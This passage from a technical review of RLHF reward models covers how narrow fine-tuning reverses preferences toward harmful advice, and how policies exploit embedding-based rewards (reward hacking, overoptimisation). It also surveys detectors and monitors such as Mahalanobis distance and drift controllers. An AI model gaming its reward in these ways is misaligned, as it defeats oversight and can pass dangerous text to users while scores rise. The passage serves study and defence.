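The Llama-based model trained on medical advice also scored the harmful answer higher in 97 per cent of legal pairs and 55 per cent of pairs about relationships. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the two harmful versions of the Llama-based model favoured the bad answer in 17 and 37 per cent of pairs. Their preference for harmful answers extended beyond medical or financial advice but was not general.

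Puri and Prakash then measured the embeddings at the last token. In the original Llama-based model, the embeddings of sound and harmful answers were 27.6 degrees apart. Fine-tuning reduced this angle to about 4 degrees, both on harmful data and on the politeness control. The angle between embeddings averaged over all tokens shrank much less, from 28.8 degrees to between 22 and 24. So fine-tuning mostly affected the position that the score head uses, and an auditor might still be able to tell sound answers from harmful ones using the embeddings of other tokens.

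The embeddings kept their length and the score head barely moved, so the scores changed because the embeddings turned. Multiplying the published lengths and cosines gives these average scores for the Llama-based model:

| Fine-tuning data | Sound answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | −0.8 | 2.8 |

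The control shows that compression alone does not reverse the ranking. Its gap shrank from 37 points to 3, but sound answers still scored higher on average. Its errors, on 9.5 per cent of pairs, may be partly due to its training data, in which the politer answers were also longer, more hedged and less specific. The harmful runs went through a similar stage. After 10 of 63 training steps, the Llama-based model had lost 70 per cent of the original difference in angle to the score head, yet harmful answers scored higher in only 3 to 8 per cent of pairs. Puri and Prakash conclude that narrow fine-tuning compresses the embeddings whatever its content, and that harmful content then turns them the wrong way.

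If the gap moves gradually from 37 points in favour of sound answers to a small margin in favour of harmful ones, it has to shrink before it reverses. The control result is puzzling because the gap shrank there too, without training on any harmful advice.

A penalty in the training loss, with a coefficient of 0.01, may explain the compression. It keeps rewards centred on zero, and is usually the coefficient times the square of the sum of the pair's two scores. For two sound answers with scores of 30, the penalty would be 0.01 × 60² = 36, while the Bradley-Terry loss for a near-tie is about 0.7. Training would then mainly push the scores of sound answers towards zero, which is where they ended up. Repeating the control without the penalty would show how much of the compression comes from narrow data.

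It is also unclear whether the reversal requires compression. When Puri and Prakash trained the underlying Llama language model on the same harmful pairs with DPO, its preference for the harmful answers rose from 25 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent, and the angle between its embeddings of sound and harmful answers grew from 19 degrees to more than 50. This suggests that a reversal doesn't require compression, but the comparison is indirect because a language model's preferences come from the probabilities of whole responses. They propose fine-tuning a reward model with a constraint that preserves its original score gaps. If harmful data still reversed its preferences, compression could not be the cause. They did not test whether a policy trained on one of the altered reward models would become harmful.

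### What average accuracy hides

These reversals barely showed up in RewardBench 2 scores. After training on harmful medical advice, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. Its safety score fell more sharply, from 96.3 to 85.3, but even that drop would not lead anyone to expect the wrong answer in seven out of eight pairs of everyday advice. Accuracy also cannot show that the gaps between the reward model's scores have collapsed.

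Blair and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels show the same thing on a smaller scale. When they swapped the positive and negative examples in 30 per cent of the training triplets, accuracy fell only from 68.6 to 67.8 per cent on natural text, but from 80.0 to 64.1 per cent on hard triplets.

Rare failures barely change an average, so cases like the missing "not" need their own, fairly large test set. A model that fails 10 per cent of the time still has a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 cases without an error, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent with similar confidence takes about 300 cases without an error. Rare failures can also become common once a policy trains against the reward model and learns to produce them.

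Averages over people can also hide losses for individuals. Decorrelated preference tuning raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy by 2.0 points for the average participant, but predictions improved for only 52 per cent of participants and worsened for 31 per cent. Some of those losses are probably due to chance, since many participants cast few votes.

Even a perfect embedding may not help when only a minority of annotators notice the danger. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators notice the missing "not" and always reject the dangerous sentence. The other 90 per cent judge by fluency, and 60 per cent of them choose the dangerous sentence. Then 54 per cent of all labels favour the dangerous sentence, and a Bradley-Terry model that fits them exactly scores it higher. Neither the embedding loss nor the agreement cost reveals the problem, because both measure how well the model fits the average annotator.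 The developer has to know who gave each label, or ask annotators about safety separately.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It scores responses separately on written criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty, and uses the weighted sum as the reward. Standard reward models trained on gender-biased preference labels largely copied the bias, while the criteria-based reward trained on the same labels passed on much less of it. The labels were biased as a whole, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a minority's objections survive.

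Rare cases remain difficult even with explicit criteria. Gaebler and colleagues wrote 329 criteria but used only 89 in their experiments, largely because many of the others described behaviour that seldom or never occurred in the data. This left too little information to estimate the weights of those criteria. A developer who wants a missing "not" to affect the score would have to set the weight for that error by hand or write examples that contain it.

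## Training a policy against an embedding-based reward

A policy trained on a reward model's scores produces more of whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality of the behaviour falls.

### Shared embeddings and unfamiliar ones

Suppose a reward model gives the same embedding, and so the same reward, to a sound dosage warning and to a copy without the word "not". Most RLHF set-ups include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for departing from its starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

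π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of response y and r(y) is its reward. Equal rewards leave the odds between the two versions unchanged, but training can make both more common. Say the starting policy writes the sound version 0.9 per cent of the time and the dangerous one 0.1 per cent, and both score 0.68 higher than every other response. At β = 0.1, the two versions then make up 90 per cent of the output, and the dangerous one alone makes up 9 per cent.

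Without the penalty, training does not keep the odds at nine to one. A small extra incentive, such as a deduction for length, can move the policy to the shorter, dangerous version without lowering the reward.

The policy can also write responses unlike any in the preference data. No training pair determined where their embeddings should lie, but the score head still scores them. With a linear head, the score keeps rising as an embedding moves along the head's weight vector, even if the text has stopped improving.

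### Rewarding stories for matching a critique

Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) met these problems in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, when they used CARP, the model that matches story passages to critiques, as a reward. Their policy was a 750-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on five-sentence stories. During PPO, it received the first five tokens of a held-out story and wrote a continuation of up to 60 tokens. The reward was CARP's similarity between the continuation and a target critique, with a KL penalty.

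The policy learned nothing for some critiques, while for others it exploited the reward and its output collapsed. Castricato and colleagues attribute these failures to CARP's many middling scores, which barely separate one continuation from another, and to its being more sensitive to some critiques than to others.

The formula for the best policy suggests why a policy learns so little from middling scores. In one published configuration, β starts at 0.2. At that value, if a fitting continuation scores 0.05 higher than an unfitting one, its relative odds rise only by a factor of e^(0.05/0.2), or about 1.28. If it scored 1 higher, they would rise by a factor of about 148.

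In preliminary experiments, the model also often confused extreme violence with humour. A policy rewarded for humour could then score well by writing violent text.

### Six labels in place of free-form critiques

Their remedy was to replace free-form critiques with a few well-separated labels:

1. They projected CARP's critique embeddings onto two dimensions and ran a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, which leaves points in sparse regions unassigned. It found 91 clusters.
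2. They read samples from each cluster, named it, merged duplicates and discarded ambiguous clusters.
3. They kept six labels: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. The average critique embedding in each cluster, computed in the original space, became its reference vector.
4. They trained a new version, CARP CoOp, to predict how well each label fits a passage, using 1,000 examples per label. In place of a written critique, it uses a learned prompt, a sequence of vectors that all labels share except for one vector specific to the label.

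The reward now depends on the log-probability of the target label. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a story gains nothing by resembling all six labels equally. But a label can get a high probability just by fitting less badly than the other five.

A second version learned to tell whether a story's main character was good, neutral or evil. CARP's critiques didn't cover this, so the researchers had GPT-J generate and label 17,157 examples.

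In the human study, 25 people each read 44 story segments and picked the label that best fitted each one. The table shows how often they picked the label the segment was generated to match. GeDi steers a language model by adjusting its next-word probabilities, and GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters.

| Generator | Topic, six options | Moral alignment, three options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% |
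| GPT-NeoX with a written prompt | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 trained on CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 trained on CARP CoOp | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% |

CARP CoOp did best on both tests and on every topic except religion. The 1,100 readings covered 36 combinations of generator and label, an average of about 30 each. If the readings were evenly spread, CARP CoOp's lead over plain CARP was about 1.6 standard errors on topics and 2.4 on moral alignment. Plain CARP's lead over GPT-NeoX was less than one standard error on either test.

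The study measured whether readers could recognise the intended label, not whether the stories were good. One sample written for imagery packs tentacles, hooked fingers and the non-word "criseness" into four sentences. It is easy to label, but a policy might produce this sort of overwritten prose by exploiting the reward.

Clustering also removed much of a developer's freedom to write any critique as the target, which had made CARP attractive. HDBSCAN put half of the critiques into a "noise" group, which probably includes many remarks about faults specific to one story. The six labels were among the best separated of the 91 clusters, so Castricato and colleagues call their results an "upper-bound" of sorts. They expect training on more labels would rarely hurt, but the human study tested only these six topics and the three moral alignments.

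### Keeping the hidden states useful for text

Another approach is to make the embeddings more reliable on unfamiliar text before policy training begins. Yang and colleagues added a text-generation loss to reward-model training for this purpose in 2024. They derived it by requiring the reward model to fit the preference data while a hypothetical policy is optimized to maximize its score. Their practical method loosens the link between that policy and the reward, so the derivation motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee resistance to exploitation.

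To measure exploitation, a "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. It labelled 20,000 preference pairs, which were used to train "proxy" reward models. Each proxy then selected the response it scored highest out of n, with n as high as 405, and the gold model scored that response.

Rare errors in the proxy reward matter more when the highest-scoring response is picked from a larger sample. If 1 per cent of responses exploit a flaw and get the highest proxy scores, the response picked is one of them 15 per cent of the time with 16 samples and 98 per cent of the time with 405.

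With seven-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score rose by 1.5 for the regularised model and by only 0.5 for the ordinary one. PPO exploited the proxies more strongly. Gold scores with the ordinary models began to fall early in training while proxy scores kept rising, whereas both scores rose with the regularised models. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, gold scores with the regularised models still rose above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

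The gold model and the larger proxies all started from versions of Mistral 7B. A policy could therefore exploit a flaw they share without lowering its gold score.

### Exploitation as an outlier

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, took nearly the opposite approach and made the embedding hold less information. Their encoder outputs a normal distribution for each response, with a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and samples the embedding from it. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss for each distribution's divergence from a standard normal. Storing more detail in the embedding increases this penalty, so the model tends to drop details that don't help predict the labels.

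This compressed space is useful for detecting exploitation. The researchers asked GPT-4 to find responses that were overcautious, off-target or repetitive, which are common results of overoptimisation. Most of these lay far from the responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained a policy on an ordinary reward model, a measure of this separation jumped between steps 600 and 700. The measure used InfoRM's embeddings, so InfoRM can monitor a policy that trains on a different reward.

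Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the tests to four language models and 15 datasets and introduced a better distance. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings before reinforcement learning, the Mahalanobis distance D of a new embedding s is given by

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation from the mean relative to the spread of the original embeddings in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The embedding (10, 0) is ten times as far from the mean as (0, 1) in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1, while that of (0, 1) is 10. If the original embeddings are normally distributed, 61 per cent of them have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 1, and practically none have a distance of 10 or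 more.

Miao and colleagues flag a response if fewer than 1 per cent of the original responses would be expected to lie as far out. During training against an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first, then rose sharply.

The choice of distance was essential for detecting exploitation. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B, exploitative and normal responses overlapped heavily in ordinary distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all of them. Many contrastive reward models use cosine similarity, so their usual measure may detect exploitation poorly. The choice of embedding also mattered, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding space did not reliably indicate exploitation.

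The researchers also used the distance D in training, by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. The table shows how often the resulting Llama 2 policy won and lost in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness, won / lost | Harmlessness, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |

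The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone had left some exploitation. It also restricted the policy less than the KL penalty did, which probably explains the large win on helpfulness. But once a policy is trained to keep D small, a small D is no longer independent evidence that its responses are sound. The tests cover only faults that GPT-4 can recognise from a short description, so they don't show whether subtler exploitation would stand out.

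### Monitoring separate preference dimensions

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL) checks the balance between dimensions for signs that the policy is exploiting the reward. The reward comes from a General Preference Model, which scores pairs of responses in several two-coordinate blocks. For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses. Within each block, GPRL averages each response's scores against the other seven. It rescales these averages to the same spread in every block before summing across blocks, so that no block dominates just because its scores are large.

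A monitor tracks each block's share of the total variance before rescaling. The drift is Σ αₗ log(αₗ/aₗ), where αₗ is block l's current share and aₗ is its starting share. With three blocks that start equal, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a drift of 0.46. When the drift exceeds 0.2, a controller reduces the weight of the block whose share has grown and strengthens the KL penalty. In this example, one correction changes the weights from 1 each to 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27.

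A Llama 3 8B policy trained with GPRL for three epochs had a length-controlled win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9 per cent for the same kind of training with a Bradley-Terry reward. With a single block, GPRL reached 44.2 per cent. With three blocks but one shared rescaling, it reached 52.3 per cent, and the average response grew from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. Using several blocks therefore accounts for the largest part of the gain over the Bradley-Terry reward.

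The controller mattered more as training went on:

| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

These results are strong evidence for the controller but weaker evidence for drift as a warning. Without the controller, the win rate fell by three points between the second and third epochs, yet drift at the end of the third was only 0.11, well below the threshold. Drift reached 0.27 by the end of the fifth, after the win rate had fallen eight points. It may have crossed the threshold briefly at other times, which would explain how the controller had already helped by the third epoch. When the threshold was lowered to 0.05, the controller also suppressed legitimate changes, and the win rate was 52.4 per cent, about the same as with no controller.

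The paper also proves that a response gets a smaller training signal if it gains on one block but its weighted losses on the others exceed that gain. A scalar reward equal to the same weighted sum would also have this property. When the paper contrasts its method with scalar rewards, it assumes that the scalar already prefers the exploitative response.

It is also uncertain what each block represents. The paper suggests contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity, but its experiments gave all blocks equal weight. If the preference model was also trained with equal weights, its training loss doesn't determine the blocks, because replacing blocks a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 leaves every total score unchanged. Suppose a and b start with equal shares and the policy's responses end up differing only in a, with b at zero. Drift rises to 0.69 in the original blocks, but in the replacement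 blocks, which fit the preferences equally well, the shares are still equal and drift is zero.

### Updating the reward model during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which updates part of the reward model after every policy step. An attention layer combines the reward model's embedding of a response with the policy's own hidden states for it, and the score head computes a reward from the result. Only this layer and the head change during training, so the updates take little computation. The original embedding has nearly all the weight at first, and its share gradually decreases.

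R2M needs no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss widens the gaps between scores.

Adding R2M to a standard algorithm, RLOO, raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent. On a summarisation task with another model, the win rate rose from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. Updating only the score head gave 31.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, so the policy's hidden states seem to help. The new layer needs training, however, because freezing it lowered the win rate to 24.4 per cent, about the same as replacing the hidden states with random noise (25.4).

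The reward model also improved. Its accuracy on held-out human-preference-style comparisons from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 per cent in the run with a Qwen policy and to 78.6 per cent in the run with a Llama policy.

This is surprising, because the training labels come from the reward model's own scores. If an exploitative response scores highest, R2M labels it "chosen" and raises its score further. R2M can therefore correct an error only if the hidden states change the ranking before the update. Better average accuracy doesn't show that R2M corrects the errors a policy exploits. The policy also moved further from its starting model with R2M, which the paper interprets as progress because win rates rose. Scores from a gold reward model or human judgements at several points in training would test that interpretation.

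### When a vector gives better warning

A scalar reward alone does little to reveal exploitation, because it rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits the reward model. An embedding vector can help if exploitation moves embeddings in a direction that is rare among ordinary responses. InfoRM provides the best evidence that this happens, at least for repetitive, overcautious and off-target responses.

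If a developer checks each coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional embedding separately and flags the most extreme 1 per cent of values, a normal response triggers about 41 false alarms on average. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this by combining the coordinates into one number with a known normal range. This number is a useful warning alongside the reward because it measures how unusual a response is rather than how good it is.

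These measures can't detect exploitation that leaves the embedding unchanged. If the dosage warning and its dangerous copy have the same embedding, they have the same distance from normal responses, the same score in every block and the same similarity to every prototype. A vector therefore makes strange responses easier to detect, but it can't distinguish responses that share an embedding. These shared embeddings are the greater safety concern because the dangerous text can look ordinary.

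Detecting those cases requires information from outside the embedding. A developer can run a separately trained encoder on the policy's outputs and keep it out of the reward, so the policy never trains against it. People should also regularly read a sample of the highest-scoring responses, including ones that no detector has flagged.
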